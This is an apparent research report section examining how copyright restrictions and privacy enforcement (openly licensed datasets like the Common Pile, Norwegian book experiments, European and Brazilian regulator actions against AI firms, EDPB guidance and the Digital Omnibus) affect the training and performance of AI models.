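A developer that obeys opt-outs still trains on a vast amount of copyrighted text, since most owners never opt out. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) tried the much stricter rule of using only openly licensed text. The team includes Kandpal and Raffel, who also estimated what it would cost to pay every writer. It collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, patents, court decisions, Wikipedia and old books. The researchers left out several collections because someone other than the copyright owner might have attached the licence.

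The strict rule and the opt-out rule sometimes give different results for the same page. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, publishes its users' posts under an open licence but blocks AI crawlers. Its posts make up 13% of the main training mix in the Common Pile experiments, but Fan and colleagues had to remove them.

In a first experiment, Kandpal and colleagues trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on each of several datasets, using 28 billion tokens per model and keeping everything else the same. The model trained on openly licensed data averaged 40.8% on seven tests. A model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web crawl, averaged 43.7%, and one trained on a less filtered crawl averaged 40.9%.

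Almost all of the gap between the model trained on openly licensed text and the one trained on FineWeb was in common-sense reasoning. The two were level on school science questions and MMLU, but the openly licensed model was 8.3 points behind on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Kandpal and colleagues point to the kinds of writing that help with HellaSwag, such as personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sport, few of which carry an open licence.

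They then trained Comma, a larger model with 7 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. The table compares it with five models of the same size that other groups had trained on the same number of tokens, mostly from ordinary web text. It also includes Qwen3 8B, a more recent model trained on 36 trillion tokens.

| Test | Comma | Five comparable models | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 42.4% | 27.8–45.2% | 77.0% |
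| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 62.6% | 70.3–77.6% | 77.0% |
| PIQA (how physical objects behave) | 70.8% | 76.0–78.0% | 78.2% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 36.5% | 11.1–27.6% | 94.5% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 35.5% | 15.9–33.9% | 67.5% |
| Average of 11 tests | 54.7% | 48.6–54.5% | 71.3% |

Comma scored slightly higher on average than the models it was compared with, lower on common sense and much higher on one of the programming tests. Programmers have released a great deal of code under open licences, so the strict rule removes a much smaller share of code than of blogs or novels. Some of the lead probably comes from the choice of comparison models, which were already old by 2025 and whose developers may have used less code. The comparison with Qwen3 suggests that a better and longer training run improves performance on programming and academic knowledge far more than giving up unlicensed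 text reduces it at this scale.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduced TinyComma, a later model with 1.8 billion parameters, trained on about 170 billion tokens from the same data. Consistent with the earlier results, it beat other openly licensed models of its size but trailed models trained on unlicensed text.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest matched pair of models in *Introducing talkie*. They wanted a model that knew nothing of the modern world, so they trained talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, all of it in the public domain in the United States. They trained a second model on modern web pages, using the same design and amount of computation. The older text makes talkie much like the model Barnett feared a strict copyright law would produce.

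Talkie came close to its twin on core language understanding and numeracy. It was further behind on knowledge, but the overall gap roughly halved once Levine and colleagues removed questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered. Models trained on the old text were much worse at programming. Even when given several examples, they produced only one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Comma's training data also lacked novels and newspapers from the last few decades, apart from a few openly licensed ones, but Comma could program, most likely because its data included code.

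Some of talkie's weakness comes from errors in transcribing old texts. When Levine and colleagues trained models on old texts transcribed by ordinary software, the models learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to 70%. A commercial developer could use newer AI transcription, which talkie's makers avoided because it inserted modern facts into the old books.

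### Books and newspapers

Blogs and web pages matter less in court than books and newspapers, whose owners bring most of the large cases. Norway has run the most direct test of the value of books and newspapers for training. After publishers asked to be paid for AI training, the government asked for evidence from the National Library, which had already digitised almost every book in Norwegian. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

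Researchers built a base dataset of 40 billion words, which excluded publishers' protected books and newspapers, and an extended dataset of 82 billion words, which included them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each dataset for about 256 billion tokens and compared the two models on 28 Norwegian tasks covering nine skills. The model trained on the extended dataset ranked higher on all nine skills, and its overall score was 6.7% better.

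To find out which texts helped, they trained the base model for another 10,000 steps on one kind of material at a time:

| Added material | Change from the base model |
|---|---|
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.5% |
| Newspapers only | +6.4% |
| Non-fiction books only | +3.2% |
| Fiction only | −1.4% |

These models were trained for longer than the base model, as well as on different text, so some of each gain may come from the extra training. The differences between the rows are more reliable. Newspapers helped most and fiction lowered the score, although it made the model's writing more varied. The tests contained little that measured skill at writing fiction, and de la Rosa and colleagues call for new ones that cover creative writing and plot.

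The Norwegian result on newspapers differs from that of Fan and colleagues, who removed news without hurting performance, most likely because Norwegian has much less other text than English. Protected newspapers added 9 billion words to a Norwegian base of 40 billion, while news made up about 4% of a much larger English collection that contained many republished articles. A ruling that protects newspapers could therefore noticeably weaken a Norwegian model but barely affect an English one.

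De la Rosa and colleagues also started two models from the weights of Mistral 7B, which was trained mostly on English, instead of from scratch. The benefit of the protected text then nearly disappeared. The extended version was better at five skills, worse at three and level on one, and the researchers were not sure that the overall difference was statistically significant. Mistral's developer has not disclosed its training data, so the model may already have been trained on similar books. A model trained on enough text of any kind may also gain little from more.

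After seeing the experiment's results, some of the rights holders objected to the release of the models, including those trained on the base dataset. The team removed about a billion words of newspaper text, trained again and got about the same performance.

Outsiders cannot control the training data of commercial models, so Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, looked for a natural experiment. They selected up to 100 short passages from each of 12,916 books, about half of them from the pirated Books3 collection. They hid a name in each passage and asked six models to supply it. For example, a model might be given two or three sentences of *The Lightning Thief* and have to supply the name Grover.

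Models might answer questions about books in Books3 better for other reasons, such as the books being more famous. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used the fact that Books3 contains far more books from some years than others, especially 2012 to 2018. If publication year affects a model's answers only by changing the chance that a book is in Books3, then better answers about books from those years are due to the collection.

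Including a book in Books3 raised accuracy by an estimated 23% for GPT-3.5, 21% for GPT-4o, and between 7% and 9% for Llama 70B, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The study found no gain for Llama 8B. These are relative gains, so they sound larger than they are. GPT-3.5 got about 12 names in 100 right on average, so a 23% gain is about three more names. The effect was larger for obscure books, presumably because the web has fewer summaries and reviews of them.

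The assumption about publication years is also questionable. A book from 2022 may be missing from an older model's training data because the developer finished collecting data before the book came out. An effect of timing would then be wrongly attributed to Books3.

Sag, who supports developers on fair use, makes a more basic objection in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*. He thinks the missing-name test, which other researchers invented to detect memorisation, reveals "almost nothing" about how well a model translates, summarises or reasons. He is right that a model could be unable to name any minor character in Books3 and still be just as useful to most people. Jia and Nagaraj concede that the test is narrow. But the result matters to anyone who wants a model with knowledge of particular books, and it suggests that publishers of unusual works have more bargaining power than publishers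 of famous ones.

### Repeated text, synthetic text and problems that a computer can check

A developer that loses text can train on the rest more than once, and the four passes that Kandpal and Raffel mention would more than make up for opt-outs. A developer that lost 8% of its 15 trillion tokens could restore the original token count by training on about 9% of the remaining text a second time.

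Repetition can't extend the training data nearly as far under the strict rule. Filtering reduced the Common Pile to about 460 billion tokens. Kandpal and colleagues reached 1 trillion by using their best sources six times, then trained a second Comma model on 2 trillion by repeating the same mix, which meant up to 16 passes over some sources. The average score rose from 54.7% to 57.4%. Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama models improved by about as much, from 53.4% to 55.8%, when their training data increased from 1 trillion tokens to 2 trillion, although both teams made other changes too.

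So heavy repetition still helped at 2 trillion tokens. But to match Qwen3's 36 trillion, a developer would have to train on the filtered Common Pile 78 times, far more than these experiments support. The supply of open text is growing, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, but frontier training sets have grown too.

Synthetic text has no such limit on volume, and K2-Horizon's developers used more than 20 times as much of it as the filtered Common Pile contains. The weakness of synthetic text as a legal substitute is its origin. Kandpal and colleagues chose not to use any because courts have not settled whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed text can be openly licensed. Levine and colleagues observe that modern models are all closely related, since each learned from the web either directly or through another model's output.

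Even the most careful projects depend on models trained on the disputed data after pretraining their own. The Apertus team filtered its fine-tuning data by licence, but scored its model's answers with one model built on Llama 3.1 and another from the Qwen family. The makers of Talkie, a 1930s model, used Claude to grade its answers and hold practice conversations with it. During this training, an earlier version of Talkie started to answer in lists, like a modern chatbot.

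Human-written instructions with permissive licences can replace some of this material. *Multi-SFT* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on permissively licensed instructions averaged 37.0% on multilingual tests and 29.1% on English ones. The version fine-tuned by the model's developer scored 36.4% and 29.3%. Neither version is much use as an assistant at that size, so the result is only weak evidence that licensing is no obstacle to fine-tuning.

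The dependence on older models makes the details of a court order important. If a judge barred a developer from training on certain books but let it keep its existing models, as the Bartz settlement did, the developer could use those models to write textbooks and exercises for training the next one. The Norwegian models that started from Mistral had a similar advantage, and leaving out the protected text barely hurt their performance. An order to delete the weights would remove this source of training text as well as the product, unless the developer could use somebody else's model. None of these experiments tested how good synthetic text would be if the model that wrote it had been trained only on open data. Comma could write some, but it would make many more mistakes than the models developers now use for this.

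Training on problems whose answers a computer can check depends least on other people's writing, but a model can learn from these problems only if it already solves some of them. The HumanEval scores in the table above count a problem as solved if any of ten attempts works. Comma solved more than a third of the problems on that basis, so reinforcement learning would have some correct answers to reward. A model like talkie would fail nearly all of them. Kandpal and colleagues stopped at pretraining, so how far reinforcement learning could improve Comma is unknown.

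### From small models to the frontier

Small models memorise little of their training data, so they are a poor guide to what a large model would lose if some of that data were removed. Jia and Nagaraj found no effect of Books3 on Llama 8B but a clear one on Llama 70B. Fan and colleagues make the same point about their own models, and add that models of 1.5 billion parameters are too weak for a serious test of mathematical or scientific reasoning. Both of their main models scored 32% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. A test like this could not have detected whether the missing pages would have helped a stronger model to reason.

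The larger Apertus model took about 7,000 times as much computation as each of the models that Fan and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Apertus is the only one of these projects with a model above 13 billion parameters, but it has no matching model trained with the disputed data for comparison.

Removing data could harm a larger model either more or less than a smaller one. A larger model retains more of each source, so it can lose more when a source is removed. But it also trains on more sources, and a fact missing from one will often appear in another. For opt-outs, the second effect seems likely to be stronger in English, because so little text is missing and so much of it appears elsewhere. Under the strict rule, a 7-billion-parameter model can train on 1 trillion tokens of open text without running short, but a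 frontier model cannot, so code is my only reason to trust the small experiments at all.

The evidence is better on which abilities would suffer first. Without protected books and news, a model would know less about particular novels, articles and medical publications, and less about everyday life if blogs were also excluded. Programming ability holds up well because so much code is open. The evidence on mathematics is thin because talkie's numeracy results cover only basic skills. Still, computer-checked problems should make up for lost text more easily in mathematics than in literature or journalism.

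This pattern weakens the hope that copyright will reduce catastrophic risk. The dangers that the nonprofits describe in their California lawsuit, such as systems that hack other computers or improve themselves, depend heavily on programming and research skills. A developer that could no longer train on novels and newspapers might have a less engaging chatbot to sell but still have a model that programs nearly as well and can help build the next one.

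## Cases in which privacy regulators stopped or delayed an AI product

Privacy regulators have interrupted AI companies' work more directly than US copyright rulings have. Since 2023 they have taken two major chatbots off the Italian market and kept Europeans' social media posts out of Meta's training data for almost a year. But there is little sign that these actions delayed the companies' next models.

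### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' personal data. The Garante also doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for its processing, gave people enough information or checked users' ages (PPC Land, *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close*, 2026). OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users.

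The Garante set its conditions on 11 April, and ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, about four weeks after the ban. By then OpenAI had explained its use of personal data more fully, added an age check for Italian users and given Europeans a form for objecting to training on their data. It did not have to delete or retrain a model. The company had released GPT-4 two weeks before the ban, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that it was not yet training GPT-5, so there was probably no large training run for the ban to interrupt.

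The Garante kept investigating and in November 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without first identifying a legal basis. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reported the fine as $15.6 million, less than six hours of OpenAI's revenue at its March 2026 rate. The Garante also ordered a six-month awareness campaign in the Italian media.

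In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled both penalties without deciding whether the training was lawful. Under the GDPR, a company normally answers for its services across the EU to the regulator of the country where it has its main European office. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the conversation leak, and Ireland's regulator recognised it as the company's European base in February 2024. The judge held that unfinished cases then had to move to Ireland. A developer can move a case away from a strict regulator by opening an office elsewhere before the decision is final. National regulators can still take urgent measures for up to three months, long enough to repeat the 2023 ban.

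Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". This count omits the Garante's €5 million fine in 2025 against the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, but that company does not build frontier models.

### Ireland's cases against Meta, X and Google

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that it planned to train its models on public posts by adults in Europe. It relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis and meant to start on 26 June. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection (2024) advised users who disliked the plan to object before that date, and the Austrian campaign group noyb complained that it breached the GDPR. Meta paused the plan on 14 June after what the Irish regulator called "intensive engagement" (*The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI*, 2024). The regulator had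 not issued a formal order. Silicon Republic reported that Meta called the outcome a "step backwards for European innovation".

Meta set a new start date of 27 May 2025, eleven months later than planned. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes Meta made in the meantime. Meta notified all users, simplified the objection form, and gave users longer to object or to make their posts private, since it had never planned to use private posts. It also added measures to remove identifying details, filter the training data and block personal information in the model's answers.

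Four days before the new date, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer organisation's request for an injunction. Because the proceedings were urgent, the court made a preliminary examination rather than holding a full trial. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and could not train as effectively by less intrusive means. It gave weight to the posts already being public and to users being able to keep theirs out.

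Meta kept releasing models during the pause, including Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta says Llama 4's training data included public Facebook and Instagram posts, so the pause presumably kept European posts out. Nobody has published a comparison that would show whether their absence affected the model. The delay was longer for European customers than for Meta's researchers. The company launched its AI assistant in the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after its US launch, and blamed European regulation.

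The same legal issue arose with posts on X. In August 2024 the Irish regulator asked the High Court for an urgent order to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts. On 8 August X agreed to stop using posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. A test version of Grok-2 came out five days later, so the case evidently did not delay that release. X made its commitment permanent in September, and the regulator opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

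A smaller delay came in June 2023, when Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard because the Irish regulator had not received enough information about Bard's effects on privacy. Google launched it there a month later with fuller explanations and more user controls.

### Brazil and Meta, Italy and DeepSeek

On 2 July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilians' posts, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it disobeyed. The authority objected to Meta's legal basis, its poor explanations, the obstacles to opting out and the use of children's posts. Meta switched off its generative AI features in Brazil, and it released Llama 3.1 while the order was in force. The authority lifted the order on 30 August, after Meta promised to notify people, simplify the objection form and leave out posts by minors.

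The Chinese developer DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January 2025 the Garante limited DeepSeek's use of Italian users' data, with immediate effect. D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* describes the limit as definitive, meaning that it had no planned end. DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea's regulator. It suspended new downloads there in February 2025 and resumed them about ten weeks later, after revising its privacy policy.

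Neither action could have much effect on DeepSeek's research, which takes place in China. DeepSeek also publishes its model weights, so an Italian company could keep running the model on its own computers.

### Orders and promises in 2026

The Italian orders of 2026 concerned much smaller targets than ChatGPT. On 3 July the Garante fined the company behind Character.AI €158,000 and ordered it to correct several breaches in the service, which lets users talk to invented characters, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Character Technologies EUR 158'000*. Later that month it stopped a broadcaster from using AI-altered clips of a rival channel's news director, as PPC Land's *Mediaset faces 30 day deadline after Italy bans Mentana deepfakes* (2026) reports. Liguori and Ciapparelli's *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff* (2025) describes a similar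 urgent order from October 2025 against ClothOff, a service that makes fake nude pictures. These orders address particular harms and do not restrict the underlying models.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has obtained promises that bear more directly on training. It issued its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* on 4 December 2026, after several weeks of talks with global technology companies. According to Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI*, unnamed companies gave "clear commitments" not to train on Europeans' private communications, such as emails and direct messages. This could close off a very large store of human writing. It is hard to say how much the companies gave up, because they may never have planned to use it.

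### What these cases can show

| Regulator and company | Main legal concern | What stopped | For how long | What the company changed | Effect on the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, OpenAI (2023) | Legal basis, information, children | ChatGPT in Italy | 4 weeks | Notices, age check, objection form | None known |
| Ireland, Google (2023) | Too little information | Bard's EU launch | 1 month | Explanations and user controls | None known |
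| Ireland, Meta (2024) | Legitimate interests | Training on Europeans' public posts | 11 months | Notices, objection form, filters | Lost some data, but releases continued |
| Brazil, Meta (2024) | Legal basis, children | Training on Brazilians' posts | 2 months | Notices, objection form, no posts by minors | None known |
| Ireland, X (2024) | Legal basis, right to object | Training on about three months of posts | Permanently | Gave up those posts | Grok-2 came out five days later |
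| Italy, DeepSeek (2025) | Refusal to accept EU law | The chatbot in Italy | No end date | Nothing known | None known |
| South Korea, DeepSeek (2025) | Information, transfers abroad | New downloads | 10 weeks | Privacy policy | None known |

Seven cases are too few to give an average delay, and the list favours cases that drew attention, such as a ban on a famous chatbot, over files that regulators closed without action. PPC Land reports that only 1.3% of GDPR cases of all kinds ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023, so a list of prominent cases makes enforcement look stricter than it usually is.

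The public record also omits some delays, because a company that postpones a product after a private conversation with its regulator has little reason to announce it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has said that several companies added safeguards before launching in the EU, and its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews five years of this kind of supervision. In Britain, ten developers of foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) have changed their practices or agreed to do so, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. Some of these changes may have taken months without anyone outside the companies knowing.

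The Garante's ban shows that a regulator can take a leading chatbot offline almost at once, and the X case shows that a company may give up data permanently rather than fight in court. To return, companies usually had to improve their privacy notices and make it easier for people to object to the use of their data. None of the companies is known to have deleted a frontier model.

The evidence on the next model is weaker than it looks in the table. A model that comes out during a pause may have finished training before the pause began, and the developer might have released a better one if it had been able to use the missing data. Studies that compare many firms before and after the GDPR can estimate average effects, but they provide little evidence about the few frontier developers.

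### How regulators decide whether training was lawful

While Meta's plan was on hold, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, for common rules. The EDPB responded with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which national regulators apply case by case.

Regulators must first decide whether the finished model contains personal data, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. Hamburg's regulator argued in July 2024 that language models store only fragments of words and the statistical links between them, and so hold no personal data. The EDPB disagreed, reasoning that information about a person can remain "absorbed" in the weights if somebody can extract it.

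Some models fail immediately, such as one that a developer has tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. For any other model, two things must be very unlikely for every person in the training data:

- that somebody could extract that person's data from the model directly
- that the model would reveal the data in answer to a query, whether or not the user was looking for it

The regulator has to consider every method that the developer or an outsider is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from the model, taking into account the method's cost and the technology available. A model whose weights anyone can download therefore needs tougher testing than one that only employees can use. The developer should show how it chose and filtered its sources, and how the model withstood known attacks. A developer without good records may be breaking the law for that reason alone.

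Large language models will often have difficulty passing this test, because they memorise some of their training data and a model fails if even one person's details can be recovered from it.

For developers that rely on legitimate interests, the EDPB spells out what each step of that test requires:

1. **A real interest.** The developer's aim must be lawful, clearly stated and not speculative. Building a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
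2. **Necessity.** The developer must have no less intrusive way of reaching that aim. If it could do so with a model that involved no personal data, using personal data is unnecessary.
3. **Balance.** In weighing people's rights against the developer's interest, the regulator considers how sensitive the data is, how much the developer collected and whether people could reasonably have expected this use. A sentence in a privacy policy does not prove that they expected it.

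A developer that would otherwise fail the third step can add safeguards. The EDPB suggests replacing real names with invented ones, leaving out websites that refuse AI crawlers, and letting anyone opt out without giving a reason. It also suggests waiting between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to object. These measures add work and some delay, but a developer can plan for them while preparing other parts of a training run.

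Necessity could become the hardest step if research keeps showing that developers can remove data with little loss of performance. For example, when Fan and colleagues removed websites that had opted out, their small model's average score did not fall. A regulator could cite such results against a developer that insisted on keeping all its data. But the argument is limited because even openly licensed text, such as court decisions and Wikipedia, contains many names.

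### When unlawful training affects later use

When a developer sells a model that it trained unlawfully and that still contains personal data, the regulator has to judge whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful too. A developer that relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for running the model will find the balancing test harder to pass, because the people concerned never had a lawful reason to expect their data to be used this way.

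A company that uses a model developed by another company has to make its own reasonable checks. It should ask where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. In principle, one adverse ruling against a developer could therefore cause trouble for its business customers, who might switch to another model without waiting for an order.

If a developer trains a model unlawfully but makes it truly anonymous before deploying it, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation and that the earlier breach should not affect it. Regulators can still punish the unlawful training. This gives developers a strong incentive to prevent models from memorising personal data, and a way to keep a model they trained unlawfully.

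The EDPB lists remedies for breaches of data protection law in training, ranging from a fine or a temporary restriction to erasing part of the dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself. Regulators must choose a proportionate measure, and they may consider its technical and financial feasibility and whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining. The more a frontier model cost to train and the more people use it, the easier it will be for its developer to argue that a lesser measure is enough.

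### Removing one person from a trained model

Training a model on a page about someone slightly changes a vast number of its weights. Other pages change the same weights, and the model also uses them for grammar, geography and everything else it does, so no single part of the model holds one person's details.

The only sure way to remove a person's data from a trained model is to delete the data and train again from the beginning. Retraining a frontier model takes months and a great deal of money, so a developer could not do it for every deletion request. Researchers have tried splitting the training data among several smaller models, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them, but these models generally perform worse than one large model trained on all the data.

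A cheaper approach, called machine unlearning, adjusts the finished weights until the model no longer produces the unwanted information. This may also damage related knowledge, and a clever prompt or a little further training can sometimes bring the information back. Proving that the information is gone is difficult. So is finding what to remove, since the person may share a name with thousands of others and appear on pages that never mention that name.

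Regulators have therefore settled for measures outside the model. The Garante's conditions for ChatGPT in April 2023 included a way for people to have false statements about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. The EDPB's suggested safeguards include filters that keep personal data out of answers and a way for people to report that a model has memorised their details. A filter that blocks a person's name also affects everyone else who shares it. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had falsely described as a convicted criminal.

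The developer can also leave the person's data out of the next training run. Frontier developers replace their models often, so this requires little more than keeping a list and searching the data before each run. Erasure requests would seriously slow development only if regulators insisted that developers immediately remove the data from existing weights.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon make it easier to train on personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Its Article 88c would recognise AI development and operation as a possible legitimate interest. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* notes that developers would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests and offer an unconditional right to object.

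Member states were slow to agree. In April 2026 a draft compromise rejected the article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In October the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, restored it as Article 88bis in its negotiating position, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). But White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council refused to narrow the definition of personal data.

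Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the Council's text would also tolerate sensitive data, such as health information, that ends up in a training set by accident. A developer that finds such data would have to delete it or, if that is technically impossible, stop it from appearing in answers or reaching third parties. This would write into law, at least for sensitive data, the compromise that regulators already accept on erasure.

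Commentators disagree sharply about how much Article 88bis would change. Cornelißen thinks the balancing step would remain, because it is part of the legal basis the article refers to, and that the article mainly confirms what companies already do. In *AI* (2026), noyb calls the text a "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail. It also points out that the safeguards the Council mentions already apply without the new article. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, welcomes the Commission's version in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) for removing legal uncertainty that has held back European developers.

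Cornelißen's reading of the balancing step seems more natural, but noyb is probably right about the direction of the change. A regulator could still object to how a company trains its models, but it would find it harder to argue that the company had no legal basis for doing so, which was one of the Garante's main complaints against OpenAI.

Accounts of the vote also differ. noyb says Germany supported the text, while *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the package. Germany's known objections concern cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, so it may have opposed the package without opposing the article on AI.

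None of this is law yet. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found that the camps in the European Parliament were still far apart in October. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-Omnibus' *Data Privacy Ranking*. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Until the three agree, regulators will keep applying the current GDPR and Opinion 28/2024.

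## Whether the costs fall on large companies or small ones

Meta and OpenAI had to rewrite privacy notices, build objection forms and filter data to satisfy European regulators, which was cheap for companies of their size. A start-up that wants to train on similar data needs much the same notices and forms, but has far less revenue to pay for them. Economists use the term "raising rivals' costs" for cases where a company gains from an expense because it hurts competitors more. The usual example is a fixed cost, which doesn't vary with the size of the business. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, while a company with $10 million spends half. The large company may even benefit overall if the cost keeps enough competitors from starting.

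A law whose costs fell mainly on small firms would hardly slow frontier developers, and might leave them with less competition. Theorists expect privacy law to have some of this effect. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) describes one model in which privacy rules impose costs on every firm but hurt small and new firms most, and another in which higher compliance costs shift innovation to established firms.

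### What happened after the GDPR

The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, so economists can compare firms before and after that date, or firms in Europe with firms elsewhere.

Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host video. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors some 27,000 popular websites used when a visitor appeared to be in France, from just before the GDPR's May 2018 deadline until that December. Within a week of the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained most.

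Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may prefer a large vendor because its product is better or because it seems more likely to obey the law. If the second reason is right, small vendors lost business because their customers were worried about legal risk, regardless of how much the vendors themselves spent on compliance.

By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had returned to their pre-GDPR levels, except in advertising, where sites still used 6% fewer vendors and concentration was 6% higher. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until late 2020, so websites may have brought vendors back once the risk looked small. The study also has no control group, because the GDPR covers foreign sites that target Europeans. Websites had been adding vendors for years before the law, so even after the recovery they could have been using fewer than they would have without it.

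The most dramatic estimates are for mobile apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and cut the arrival of new ones by 47%. Few people had used the apps that disappeared. The missing new apps were the greater loss, because developers can't predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps.

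A response from the University of Oxford (2022) attributes most of the departures to Google, which had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, its first big clear-out in ten years. Google's store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day in March 2018, about two months before the GDPR took effect, and Apple's store had no similar drop. This objection is convincing for apps leaving but less so for new apps, since Janßen and colleagues found that arrivals fell by about half on Apple's store too. But that decline began before the GDPR took effect, perhaps because developers saw the law coming or because both stores were filling up anyway.

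*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) has better evidence on whether size matters. It uses a large cloud computing company's records of how much data 37,304 firms stored and how much computing they used. The paper compares the change among EU firms with the change among US firms in the same industry that had similar earlier usage (difference-in-differences). Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms were storing 26% less data and using 15% less computing than the comparison implied.

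They then estimated that data would have to become 22% more expensive on average for firms to behave like this, with the figure at 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth. Because data is a small part of what most firms spend, total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%.

The estimate depends on a model of how firms combine data and computing, and any shift away from data that the model cannot otherwise explain is counted as a cost of the law. It also leaves out fixed costs, such as employing a data protection officer, which are the most likely to disadvantage small firms. Surveys that Demirer and colleagues cite put the cost of compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. The large firms pay about 40 times as much, but many have far more than 40 times the revenue.

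Young companies also found it harder to raise money. After the GDPR took effect, the number of monthly deals in EU technology ventures fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, and by 30.3% for ventures under three years old. These figures come from a later version of the study by Jia, Jin and Wagman, which used investment data from January 2014 to April 2019. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) summarises the results.

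Deals with foreign investors fell most. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) puts the relative fall at 22% for deals with investors from outside the EU and 12% for deals with investors from the venture's own country. A follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), estimates that deals led by US investors fell by 20.6%. Its estimate of a 13% fall in deals led by EU investors was not statistically significant, so the law may not have deterred European investors at all.

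Comparing Europe with the United States may exaggerate the damage. If an investor backs a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin, the gap grows by two deals, although Europe has lost only one. MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* reports that the researchers acknowledged they could not tell whether money had moved to US ventures. But they found a similar fall relative to countries outside both the EU and the US, so double counting is less likely to explain most of the result.

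### From apps and websites to frontier models

None of these studies includes a frontier developer as such, and costs varied widely among the companies they cover. A compliance bill of $70 million, the highest in the surveys, would be less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in three months of 2026. A company that can afford the chips for a frontier model can also afford privacy lawyers, so compute is a much higher barrier to entry than data protection law. The law probably has more effect on smaller companies that adapt existing models or sell specialised ones.

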